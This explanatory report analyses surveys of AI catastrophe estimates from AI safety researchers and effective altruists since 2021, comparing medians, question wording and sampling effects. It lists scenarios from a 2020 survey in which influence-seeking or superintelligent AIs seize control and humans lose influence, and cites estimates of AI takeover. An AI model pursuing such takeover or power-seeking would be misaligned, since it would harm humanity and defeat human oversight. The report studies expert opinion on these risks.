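# Estimates of AI catastrophe within the AI safety and effective altruism communities since 2021

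## What these estimates are and who gives them

Estimates of AI catastrophe are the probabilities people give for advanced artificial intelligence leading to human extinction or a comparable, permanent disaster. A person's estimate is informally called their p(doom). Since about 2021, researchers and volunteers have repeatedly collected these estimates from three overlapping groups: AI safety researchers, members of the effective altruism movement, and readers of the website LessWrong.

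It is hard to tell whether people in these communities have grown more worried since 2021. Surveys of researchers in 2020 and 2021 gave medians from 10% to 30%, depending on the question, and a February 2026 survey of attendees at a meeting of AI safety leaders gave 25%. Estimates can therefore appear to have risen or fallen, depending on which earlier figure is used for comparison. Aggregates, such as means and medians, summarise many people's estimates in one number. As the models improved, aggregates could have risen, fallen or split into camps because different people answered, even if nobody changed their mind.

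### The people

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Some do technical work, much of it called alignment research, on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Others work on governance, meaning laws, company policies and agreements between states. Effective altruists try to work out where money or effort does the most good. Many focus on reducing the risk of human extinction, while others prefer global health or animal welfare. LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning, founded in 2009, whose members took up AI risk early. The concerned community consists of the people in these circles who treat AI catastrophe as a serious possibility.

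The AI safety and effective altruism communities overlap, but their members differ. In 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists, nearly all of them recruited through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The alignment researchers were mostly under 30 and 84% male, while the effective altruists were mostly over 30 and 60% male. The effective altruists rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk, but expected other effective altruists to put AI risk first. A survey that reaches more effective altruists and fewer alignment researchers may well produce lower estimates of AI catastrophe. AE Studio excluded people who do technical alignment work from the effective altruist sample, which probably makes the two groups look further apart than they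 are.

LessWrong also shares readers with Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. According to *2022 Survey Results*, a report on that year's LessWrong census, 88 of the 184 people (48%) who answered a question about the blog's reader survey had taken it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021) contrasts earlier surveys of AI experts in general with a newer one of people who had already made AI safety or governance their career. The second group gives higher figures than most AI researchers do, which is unsurprising because worry about AI is a large part of why its members took those jobs.

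### Why they put numbers on it

Effective altruists use probability estimates to compare causes on a common scale. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 10% from AI whose goals conflict with ours, about 3% from engineered pandemics and about 0.1% from nuclear war. Someone who accepts even the rough proportions has a reason to devote their next donation, or their career, to reducing the risk from AI. Aird (2020), who collected these and dozens of other estimates in a public database, quotes Ord as saying that his figures are meant "to show the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability".

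Numbers also show how far apart two people are when both might otherwise have called a risk "small but real". James Fodor, a critic of Ord's book, gave an estimate of 0.05%, two hundred times lower than Ord's, and explained that he gave a figure largely to illustrate the extent of the disagreement. Part of the gap exists because Fodor was estimating only one route to catastrophe.

The people who give these estimates don't always trust them. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, called his own 10% estimate "kind of a random number" and said he would give entirely different numbers if asked again. If one careful person's answer can vary that much, a shift of a few points in the median of forty people is weak evidence that opinion has changed.

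### Five invented answers

Most of what can go wrong in reading these surveys shows up in a very small one. Suppose an organiser asks ten people for the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and five reply:

- Ana: 2%
- Ben: 8%
- Chloe: 10%
- Dev: 40%
- Eva: 90%

The **mean** is the sum of the answers divided by five, which is 30%. Eva's answer accounts for 18 of those 30 points. The **median** is the middle answer, Chloe's 10%, and it would stay at 10% if Eva had said 50% or 99%. The **interquartile range** runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile and holds the middle half of the answers, here from Ben's 8% to Dev's 40%. Estimates of AI catastrophe usually look like this, with many low answers and a few very high ones, so the mean is usually higher than the median. Comparing one year's mean with another year's median can therefore show a trend even if the answers haven't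 changed.

An **existential catastrophe** is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, a 2025 forum post that puts the AI risk by 2100 at 50%, uses nearly the same definition. The second half of the definition includes **disempowerment**, a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control over what happens to them. Suppose Dev's 40% consists of 10% for extinction and 30% for disempowerment. If the organiser had asked only about extinction, Dev would have answered 10%, and the mean would have dropped from 30% to 24% while the median stayed the same.

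Estimates depend on dates as well as definitions. An estimate's **horizon** is the date by which the catastrophe must happen to count. Chloe expects dangerous AI to come late, so only 4 of her 10 percentage points fall before 2100. If the question had a horizon of 2100, she would answer 4% and the median would be 8%.

Then there are **conditional estimates**, which take some event for granted. Ben thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone ever builds AI able to outperform humans at nearly everything, and a 16% chance of catastrophe if someone does. Since he sees no danger from lesser systems, his overall figure is the product:

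P(catastrophe) = P(such AI is built) × P(catastrophe, given that it is built) = 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08

Asked the conditional question, Ben says 16%. Asked the plain one, he says 8%. Both answers come from the same beliefs.

Five of the ten people replied, so the **response rate** is 50%. If the other five all thought the subject far-fetched and would have said 1%, the median of all ten would be 1.5% rather than 10%. That difference is **non-response bias**, the error that arises when people who don't answer hold different views from those who do. **Self-selection** is a wider term that covers any effect of people's views on whether they join the community, get an invitation, answer, or let the organiser publish their answer.

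A year later, Ben has changed jobs and ignores the survey. Fay, who joined the field because AI alarmed her, answers 50%. Everyone else repeats last year's figure. The answers are now 2%, 10%, 40%, 50% and 90%, and the median has risen from 10% to 40% although nobody changed their mind. This is a **composition effect**, a change in an aggregate caused by a change in who answers.

Estimates can also spread out without changing the mean or median, so someone who tracked only those averages would miss the change. If the original five estimates drifted apart to 1%, 2%, 10%, 45% and 92%, the mean would still be 30% and the median 10%, but the interquartile range would widen from 8–40% to 2–45%.

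### Four kinds of source

The real answers come from four kinds of exercise, and each has its own blind spot.

In a survey of invited researchers, the organiser sends a questionnaire to a chosen list of people or organisations. Because the organiser knows roughly how many people received it, readers can calculate a response rate, and if respondents name their employer or type of work, readers can compare subgroups. These surveys are the best evidence of what a defined group thought at a given date. However, they don't capture the views of people who didn't respond, and few organisers have surveyed the same list again years later.

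Elicitations at meetings are similar, except that the hosts choose the guests, partly for taking the subject seriously. They reach senior people who ignore most questionnaires, but the guests have often read the same memos and talked to each other that week.

Of the four, only the census is designed to be repeated. Volunteers have run one on LessWrong, with interruptions, since 2009, and have kept some questions the same, so it is the natural place to look for a trend. But anybody can fill it in, and turnout varies widely. *2022 Survey Results* lists 3,083 respondents in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 186 in 2022, so the readers who answer in one year may have little in common with those who answered in another.

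Open forum polls are quick and cheap to run, but they are the weakest guide to overall opinion. Anyone who sees the post can answer, and no one knows how many people saw it without answering. The polls can still show how answers are related within the sample, such as whether respondents who expect advanced AI soon also expect it to go badly.

### Figures from before 2021

The oldest estimate that later writers still cite comes from an informal questionnaire given at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford on 17–20 July 2008. Participants gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported a median of 5% for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The median for extinction was also 5% for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 2%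 for engineered pandemics and 1% for nuclear war. For extinction from any cause, it was 19%.

Participants also estimated the chances that each threat would kill at least a million people and at least a billion. The median estimates for nuclear war were 30% for a million deaths, 10% for a billion and 1% for extinction. For AI they were 10%, 5% and 5%. Participants apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably go on to kill everyone. This view helps explain why the community worries more about AI than about dangers that seem more likely to cause a disaster short of extinction.

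Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They did not report how many people responded, and they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. If so, the true medians were lower. So the 5% is a reasonable indication of little more than what one group of interested people thought in 2008.

Other early figures measure other things, as a selection from Aird's database shows:

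| Year | Who | What the figure covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Oxford conference (median) | Extinction by 2100 from superintelligent AI | 5% |
| 2014 | Stuart Armstrong | Humanity not surviving AI, no horizon | 33–50% |
| 2017 | Survey of AI experts | "Extremely bad" long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence | 5% |
| 2019 | Paul Christiano | Share of the future's expected value lost through failure to align AI | about 10% |
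| 2020 | Toby Ord | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 | about 10% |
| 2020 | Rohin Shah | Existential catastrophe from AI that works against humans | about 5% |
| 2020 | Buck Shlegeris | Existential catastrophe from AI, no horizon | 50% |
| 2020 | James Fodor | Unaligned AI over the next 100 years, one route only | 0.05% |

The step from the Oxford estimate of 5% in 2008 to Ord's 10% in 2020 may not mean that concern doubled. Ord counted disempowerment and other permanent losses as well as extinction, and his figure is one person's estimate, while the 5% is the median of a group. Either difference could account for the whole step. The estimates also cover different periods, 92 years and 100 years, but the extra eight years explain almost none of the increase. Aird adjusts for such gaps by assuming the same risk every year, so if the risk over *n* years is *p*, the yearly risk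 *r* satisfies 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n* = *p*. Under that rule, the Oxford 5% becomes about 5.4% over a full century. The assumption suits asteroids better than AI, where the danger depends on when somebody builds the relevant systems.

Aird also warns that the estimates are unlikely to be very independent, because many of these people had read each other's numbers and talked at length. The eight rows therefore provide much less evidence than eight independent opinions would. The choice of respondents also mattered in a 2012–2014 survey that Astral Codex Ten describes. People in the philosophy of AI and similarly speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while people in ordinary technical AI research put it at around 7%.

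### Language-model milestones

These dates give a rough scale for placing the later surveys.

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and language models reach a mass public.
- **14 March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- **12 September 2024:** OpenAI releases a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers.
- **20 January 2025:** The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model that anyone can download.
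- **7 August 2025:** OpenAI releases GPT-5.
- **April 2026:** Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview becomes the first model to beat a small simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability.
- **November 2026:** Anthropic introduces Claude Fable 5.2.

The researcher surveys of 2020 and 2021 predate everything on this list. The February 2026 meeting took place after GPT-5 and before Claude Mythos Preview, so its 25% estimate cannot reflect anything that happened from April 2026 onwards.

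## Choosing a starting point: two researcher surveys from 2020 and 2021

Judging whether estimates have risen or fallen requires an earlier number for comparison. The 2008 Oxford questionnaire is too old, but two surveys of invited researchers are better candidates. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) ran the first in August 2020 and reported it in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. Bensinger (2021) reported the second, from May 2021, in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*. The organisers of both surveys approached people at named organisations and kept at least a rough count of how many they asked. The medians differ by a factor of two or three, even though four organisations were on both lists.

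### Bensinger's survey of May 2021

Rob Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group whose members tend to be pessimistic about AI. In 2021 he argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI before 2070 was too low. He also thought effective altruists tended to publish lower numbers than AI safety researchers believed. He supported this with a prediction he had made in 2017 about researchers' views, which he then decided to test.

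He sent a short form directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. A contact at each of five other organisations passed the form on to everyone there who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work. The five were OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. The form was open from 3 to 26 May, although some people received it only on 17 May. About 117 people got it and 44 replied, a response rate of roughly 38%.

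The figure of 117 is approximate. CHAI's contact gave a number from memory. FHI's contact shared the form widely and thought five to eight of the recipients might not really belong in the survey. At OpenAI, the form was posted in a chat channel with 85 members, with a request that only people who fitted the description reply. OpenAI's share of the 117 is a guess at how many members fitted it.

Bensinger's two questions asked about the same outcome, that "the overall value of the future will be drastically less than it could have ...", but gave different causes. In one, here called the safety-research question, the cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". In the other, the misalignment question, it was "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". Respondents could enter any probability. Neither question specified a time horizon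 or used the term "existential catastrophe", though respondents could see the survey's title, "Existential risk from AI".

Three notes came with the questions. One defined technical AI safety research as good-quality technical work on getting highly capable AI to produce reliably beneficial long-term outcomes. Another told respondents to answer the safety-research question by comparing our future with that of an otherwise similar world that had made a huge effort on technical safety. As an example of such an effort, Bensinger suggested ten thousand top researchers, running as computer emulations of human brains, who work on the problem for 200 subjective years before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board. He did not want a comparison with a world to which God had handed a perfect program. The last note explained that there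 were two questions because someone might expect misaligned AI to cause a catastrophe even after that effort, and would then give a lower answer to the safety-research question than to the misalignment question.

The median answer to the safety-research question was 20%, and the mean was about 30%. For the misalignment question, the median was 30% and the mean was about 40%. These figures cover 43 people, because one respondent objected to giving a single number and instead gave ranges of 10–50% and 10–90%. Answers to the misalignment question ranged from 2% to 98%.

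Respondents could name their employer, and 27 did. The table shows mean answers by employer, next to the forecasts that one forum reader made before seeing any results.

| Employer | Answers | Safety-research question: mean (forecast) | Misalignment question: mean (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 13% (11%) | 21% (15%) |
| FHI | 10 | 19% (7%) | 27% (11%) |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% (15%) | 39% (18%) |
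| MIRI | 5 | 70% (50%) | 80% (60%) |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 16% (6%) | 35% (8%) |
| DeepMind | 0 | none (6%) | none (8%) |
| Not given | 16 | 33% | 45% |

The MIRI answers are unusually high, but there are only five of them. Without them, the mean for the misalignment question falls from 40% to 35% and the median stays at 30%. Some rows show averages that are far from any individual answer. For example, the two people from CHAI or Berkeley answered 15% and 63%, which average to 39%.

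Answers also differed by type of work. Bensinger published every answer with the names removed, and 26 respondents had ticked only the box for technical safety research, while ten had ticked only governance or strategy. The technical researchers' median was 22.5% on the safety-research question and 35% on the misalignment question. The strategy researchers' medians were 12% and 16.5%. However, there were only ten strategy researchers, and on the misalignment question six of them answered 18% or less and the other four answered 50% or more, so a couple of different respondents could have moved their median a long way.

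Many respondents added that they didn't trust their own numbers. One technical researcher, who gave 68% and 63%, wrote that a few more hours of thought or a change of mood could shift the answers by tens of percentage points. An OpenAI researcher with about six years in the field, who gave 10% and 30%, noticed that their figures had barely moved in the previous two years and wondered whether to look for evidence that might change them.

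### What people had predicted

Bensinger published his methods in *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* (2021) and invited readers to guess the results before he posted them. Most guessed too low.

Michael Aird, who maintained the public database of risk estimates, predicted a mean of 14% and a median of 6% for the safety-research question. The actual mean was 30% and the median was 20%. He expected MIRI staff to average 40% and everyone else 7%. MIRI staff averaged 70%, and people who named another employer averaged about 19%. His own answer was 4%, and he found it a little odd to be so far below what he expected of people who knew the subject better than he did.

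The forecasts in the table were too low for every employer that had any respondents. The reader who made them called the errors systematic and attributed them to a relatively optimistic outlook. For Open Philanthropy, the misalignment forecast was 8% and the actual mean was 35%. A third reader guessed that answers to both questions would average around 20%, with a wide spread, and came closer than most. Another forecast a median of 10% and a mean of 18% for the safety-research question, but later called that forecast strange because their own answer was 20%, exactly the actual median.

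Bensinger, by contrast, had expected more concern than he found. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would assign a probability above 10% to a claim close to the safety-research question. Of the 19 technical or strategy researchers in his survey who named one of those employers, 11 (58%) did so, as did 10 of the 15 (67%) who did technical work. He thought the shortfall partly reflected shifts in the field since 2017 and partly cast doubt on his original claim. There is no way to tell how much each contributed, because his 2017 figure came from private conversations and he had no survey from that year for comparison.

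The forecasters read the same forum as the respondents, and some worked with them, but they still misjudged the respondents' views by ten or twenty points. A general impression that "everyone was less worried back then" is about as trustworthy as their forecasts.

### The survey of August 2020

Clarke and colleagues sent their survey to 135 researchers and received 75 responses (56%). Their list covered twelve organisations, plus some independent researchers whom those organisations recommended. It included FHI, MIRI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy, as Bensinger's did, but not OpenAI or DeepMind. The other eight ranged from Mila, an academic AI laboratory in Montreal, to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. The organisers looked for people who had taken the time to form their own views about existential risk from AI.

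They mainly wanted to know *how* researchers expected things to go wrong. Respondents therefore supposed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had already happened, and divided the probability among five scenarios and a remainder:

- "Superintelligence": a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world. The name comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book.
- Influence-seeking AIs: training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence, and once they are capable enough, humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
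- Easy-to-measure goals: AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence.
- War: developments in AI aggravate a war between humans, who then cause the catastrophe deliberately, with nuclear or other weapons.
- Misuse: one or more actors intentionally use AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, outside such a war.

The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other scenarios" it was 20%. These estimates are all conditional, so the 10% for war means that war accounts for a tenth of the total risk from AI, however large that risk is. Respondents disagreed a good deal despite the similar medians. For every scenario at least one person answered 70% or more, and for "Superintelligence" the interquartile range ran from 5% to 20%. They were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence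 of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. Because they were reporting changes in their own views, a change in who answered cannot explain the result. But memory is unreliable, and the figure concerns only one route to catastrophe. The organisers pointed out that somebody could have lowered their estimate because other scenarios now seemed likely to happen first.

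The three organisers' post omitted the most important figure for a starting point, respondents' probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time. One of the organisers gave it in a comment under Bensinger's results. The median was 10% and the mean was 23%. For a catastrophe within the next 50 years, the median was 5% and the mean was 12%. Respondents gave higher estimates for a world in which effective altruists and people with similar ideas put no further work or money into AI safety and governance, with a median of 25% and a mean of 32%.

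The organisers used the usual definition of an existential catastrophe but extended it from humans to all intelligent life that began on Earth. A catastrophe counted as "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This included catastrophes that AI causes directly, those in which it is a significant risk factor, and futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

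### Why did the broader question get the lower median?

That definition is much broader than Bensinger's misalignment question. AI that does exactly what a dictator wants would count for Clarke and colleagues but not for Bensinger. The organiser who posted the 10% median wrote that, for this reason, "our results should be even higher than Rob's". They were much lower, with a median of 10% against Bensinger's 30% and a mean of 23% against his 40%.

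The gap widens when the questions are made comparable. In the 2020 survey, the median respondent assigned 50% of the conditional probability to the three scenarios involving misaligned AI. Half of 10% is 5%, so about 5% may be the fairer figure to compare with Bensinger's 30%. This is approximate, since the product of two medians needn't equal the median of the products, but some error wouldn't close a sixfold gap.

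Wording could have raised Bensinger's numbers even though his question was narrower. He suggested that a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds more likely than an "existential catastrophe", which some people take to mean extinction however it is defined. It was also unclear how much loss counted as drastic. Toby Ord holds that any existential catastrophe destroys most of our potential. Bensinger thought that losing a tenth of the reachable galaxies would qualify, but he didn't put that in the survey. One respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, complained of not knowing whether to count a wonderful future that could have been far better still, and "split the difference".

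Some respondents said how they would have answered under a different reading of the question. An FHI strategy researcher who answered 50% on the misalignment question gave about 15% under the most plausible narrow reading. Another respondent would have gone from 56% to 38%, and a MIRI researcher from 96% to 85%. Using these three lower figures leaves the median at 30%. But most respondents left no such comment, and some of them may have read the question just as loosely.

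The 2020 definition was also unclear about catastrophes from too *little* AI. An organiser confirmed that it was meant to include them, for example a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AGI would have prevented had anyone built one, but a respondent remembered being unsure whether to count them. Including them can only raise an estimate, so this ambiguity makes the low median harder to explain. *Lessons learned running the Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), the organisers' account of what they would do differently, warns that respondents can answer different questions without anyone noticing when the answers are averaged.

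A reader of Bensinger's results raised another possibility, that the very high answers came from people who had read the questions as conditional and given the chance of losing most of the future's value *if* AI turned out misaligned. Someone replied that at least one person working on long-term AI risk did hold a probability that high for the question as written. This makes the high answers believable, but other respondents may still have misread the questions.

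An obvious possible explanation for the gap between the surveys is the share of respondents who worked at MIRI. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey (19%), but only 1 of 43 in the 2020 survey (2%). This difference explains part of the gap between the means but none of the gap between the medians, since Bensinger's median stays at 30% without the five MIRI staff. Some people who left the employer field blank may also have worked at MIRI. Excluding them as well leaves 22 people who named another employer, with a median of 26% and a mean of 28% on the misalignment question.

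OpenAI's absence from the 2020 list doesn't help explain the difference between the surveys either. Its staff gave some of the lowest answers in Bensinger's survey, and leaving them out would raise his median from 30% to 40%.

The remaining possible explanation for the lower 2020 median is that Clarke and colleagues approached eight organisations that Bensinger did not. Bensinger noted that their list had fewer AI researchers, more small groups, and more groups for which advanced AI was not the main focus. If the people at those eight organisations resembled his own strategy researchers, whose median on the misalignment question was 16.5%, they would have lowered the 2020 median considerably. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it because the 2020 survey's three organisers promised that only they would see the raw answers.

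Bensinger acknowledged that knowing who ran his survey may have biased respondents. Those who had followed his argument on the forum may have anchored on it, or may have wanted to agree with an organiser who was known to be worried. He found that his colleagues' response rate was not unusually high, since they made up 15% of the people he asked and 19% of the respondents who named an employer. Response rates were also almost the same whether people received the form early or late in May. These checks concern who replied, and only a rerun under a neutral name could have shown whether respondents raised their estimates to suit him. Aird doubted that the effect could be very large.

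Several people in the discussion thread thought that public estimates run low because high ones sound unhinged. Bensinger argued that calling a risk unlikely but worth worrying about makes someone sound like a sober scientist, while calling it likely makes them sound like a doomsday prophet. He added that pessimists might fear starting a panic, or being accused of it, and might not want to do the work of defending an unusual view.

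One respondent to the 2020 survey described feeling a pull toward lower estimates. When talking with people who might be put off, this person had twice noticed unintentionally giving uncharacteristically low probabilities for the early arrival of very advanced AI. The respondent felt a similar unease about writing 65% on the survey for things to which reputable effective altruists would presumably give only 10%, but wrote 65% anyway.

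Reluctance of this kind might explain why Bensinger's results were higher than most estimates people had published under their own names (about the fourth highest of some fifteen, by Aird's count). It is a poor explanation for the gap between the two surveys, because both hid respondents' identities. Aird pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys, including the 2020 one, had produced lower figures than Bensinger's. If anything, the 2020 respondents had less reason to hold back, because only three people would see their answers, while Bensinger posted each response online with the name removed.

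Bensinger let people type a number, while Clarke and colleagues offered a list from 0.0001% to 100%, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger thought this signalled that low answers were normal, although he doubted that listing them first made much difference. The organisers used a list because, according to *Lessons learned*, people reason poorly about very small probabilities when they have to type them in. The answer format can have an enormous effect. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and about 750,000 times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X". Researchers who work with probabilities every week are presumably less affected by the format. Still, a list with ten choices from 0.5% to 9% and none between 10% and 15% could easily keep a median at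 10%.

Both samples were small, so chance could explain some of the difference between the two surveys. Of the 43 people who answered Bensinger's misalignment question, 34 gave more than 10%. At most 37 of the 75 respondents to the 2020 survey can have done so, since their median was 10%. If both groups were random draws from one population, a difference that big would occur far less than once in a hundred tries. On Bensinger's safety-research question, 27 of the 43 gave more than 10%, and chance alone could produce that difference from the 2020 survey about one time in six.

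So chance and MIRI's presence are too weak to explain the gap between the medians, and reluctance would have had the opposite effect. The most likely causes are the mix of organisations and the list of options, and the phrase "drastically less" probably contributed. None of these three reflects a change in how dangerous AI looked between August 2020 and May 2021, so the tripling of the median over those nine months almost certainly doesn't mean that concern tripled.

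### Which number to start from

Now suppose that a later survey gives a median of 25%, as the February 2026 meeting did.

| Starting median | Survey | What the estimate covers | Step to a later 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI within 50 years | up 20 points |
| 10% | Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI at any time | up 15 points |
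| 20% | Bensinger, 2021 | Drastic loss from too little technical safety research | up 5 points |
| 30% | Bensinger, 2021 | Drastic loss from AI not doing what its deployers intended | down 5 points |

The 10% and 30% figures are both real medians from surveys of AI safety researchers. The later typical estimate is two and a half times the first but lower than the second, so someone could start from 10% to argue that the community has become alarmed, or from 30% to argue that experience with real language models has calmed people down. Starting from Bensinger's mean of 40% would also suggest a fall, since almost any later median looks low beside it.

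The five-point steps are too small to interpret. Four more answers above 40% would have raised Bensinger's misalignment median from 30% to 40%, and more than seventy of the people he asked did not reply.

It makes sense to choose the starting value before looking at the later one, based on the question asked and the people surveyed. For a later question about any existential catastrophe from AI, with no time limit, the 10% is the closer match, and it also comes from the larger survey with the better response rate. However, only that survey's summary figures are public, so nobody can recalculate the median for, say, technical researchers alone. For a later question about AI escaping its makers' control, put to a group made up mostly of technical researchers, Bensinger's 30% is closer, and his published answers allow that sort of recalculation. Where neither matches well, it is safer to treat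 the starting point as somewhere between 10% and 30%. A later median of 50% would then be a rise and one of 3% a fall, but one of 25% would be inside the range, leaving the direction of change unclear.

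## Matching questions before comparing: the 2026 survey of AI safety leaders

The 25% median from February 2026 is above the 10% that Clarke and colleagues found in 2020 and between the 20% and 30% medians for Bensinger's two questions in 2021. Calling this a rise or a fall requires knowing what the 2026 respondents were estimating.

### The summit and its survey

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that runs events for effective altruists, holds the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people who work on reducing existential risks. According to *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, CEA's announcement of that year's meeting, a committee of eight advisers picked some of the guests for their work and for how much they could help other guests. CEA also asked roughly 25 people to recommend contacts who might be less well known elsewhere in the community.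 It expected about 160 guests, a tenth of the attendance at one of its large EA Global conferences, and they would all stay together throughout the meeting.

CEA wanted a mix of people who work directly on existential risk and people who support that work, for example by making grants. It wrote that it was not trying to gather the people doing the most valuable work on existential risk. The organisers of the 2026 survey made a stronger claim, describing their respondents as "leaders and key thinkers". They may also have chosen guests differently that year.

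Before the 2026 summit, the organisers sent guests a questionnaire about existential risk, the arrival of AGI, and how the community should divide its resources. They published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them. They did not say how many people they had invited or how many had answered but declined to share, so the response rate is unknown. If the summit was as large as the 2023 one and every guest got the questionnaire, 59 answers would be about 37% of the guests, close to the 38% who replied to Bensinger in 2021. The organisers acknowledged that publishing only the shared answers adds a second selection effect to the choice of guests. Outsiders cannot tell whether the missing answers were higher or lower.

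The risk question was "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%, with the middle half of answers running from 14% to 50%. The most common ten-point range was 20% to 29%, and nobody answered below 5% or above 95%.

Respondents also gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI. The organisers defined AGI as AI that can do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers use it. The median year was 2033 and the latest was 2045.

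People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the link was weak. The correlation between the expected year of AGI and the risk estimate was −0.25, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means a perfect downward line. Expected dates therefore account for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates (the square of the correlation). If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still appear in about one in eighteen samples of 59 people.

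The true link between dates and risk could be somewhat stronger. Several respondents said they gave later dates because the definition included physical jobs, such as construction and cutting hair, and one said their dates would be one to three years earlier for computer work alone. Someone who fears AI that can do research, but expects robots to lag behind, would have given a late date and a high risk estimate. Still, most of the disagreement about risk must come from something other than dates. Memos that guests wrote for the summit suggest one source. Some argued that alignment might be solvable and that developers had largely dealt with the worrying behaviour in recent models. Others thought current models were already misaligned in ways that would be existentially dangerous in more capable ones.

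### What respondents counted as disempowerment

The organisers published no definition of "permanent human disempowerment", and comments show that respondents interpreted it differently. One did not count a future in which humans' considered preferences still have a major influence, even if humans as they exist today are gone. Another counted only futures in which humanity has lost control and few or none of its values survive. This respondent excluded a deliberate handover to a successor species that shares many human values, even if AIs then make the decisions.

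A third respondent put extinction below 10% and disempowerment much higher, but added that disempowerment may not make the future bad. A fourth attributed most of their probability to the indirect effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. They also wondered how much control most people have over their own time even today.

Suppose AIs end up running the world well, by values most people would endorse, and humans can never take back control. The third respondent would apparently count this, but the first two would not. The 25% is therefore a median of answers to at least two slightly different questions, and there is no way to know how many people answered each.

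The choice of outcome can change a number a great deal. In the online discussion of the results, Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, that a takeover would lead to literal human extinction about 25% of the time, within 300 years. Multiplying the two gives

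0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09

so about 9% for a takeover in the next decade that ends in extinction. Someone with these beliefs could give 35% or 9% depending on whether the question was about losing control or dying out. In 2020 Shlegeris had put existential catastrophe from AI at 50%, with no time limit. The 35% looks like a fall, but it covers only ten years, so it says nothing about whether he had become less worried.

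### Earlier meetings

The obvious comparison for the 25% would be the answer to the same question at an earlier summit, but nobody appears to have published one. In *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, Todd (2024) reported on more than 25 conversations he had around the February 2024 summit and a related conference, mostly with senior managers and researchers whom he could not name. One theme was a big increase in the number of people working on AI safety. This is not an estimate of risk, but it matters for any later comparison because newcomers may have different views from the people already there.

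The closest published surveys come from the Meta Coordination Forum, a smaller CEA meeting for people who run or fund the effective altruism community. In August 2023, 41 of the 45 people who received the pre-event survey answered it. Their estimates included the chance that effective altruists were completely neglecting some major cause, but not the chance of an AI catastrophe. The organisers sent another survey to 54 AI safety experts at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI. Of these, 19 replied, and all were concerned about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. That survey focused on shortages of talent and infrastructure and on the field's relationship with effective altruism.

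The forum surveys asked how effective altruists should divide their resources over the next five years, but the answers are a poor substitute for risk estimates. In 2023 the average share for reducing existential risk from AI was 47%. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, a report on 25 attendees by a research group that works closely with effective altruist organisations, gives an average of 27% for work on AI. Using these shares to measure concern would suggest that it fell steeply in a single year.

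The two questions differ, though. In 2023 respondents split the total among six purposes. In 2024 they divided only financial resources, among a longer list of causes with separate entries such as community-building, which got 10%. A longer list tends to leave less for each item. Grouping the answers more broadly partly corrects for this, but the fall is still large. The three kinds of existential risk and other work on the long-term future together got about 74% in 2023, and the corresponding category of "longtermist" causes got 45% in 2024.

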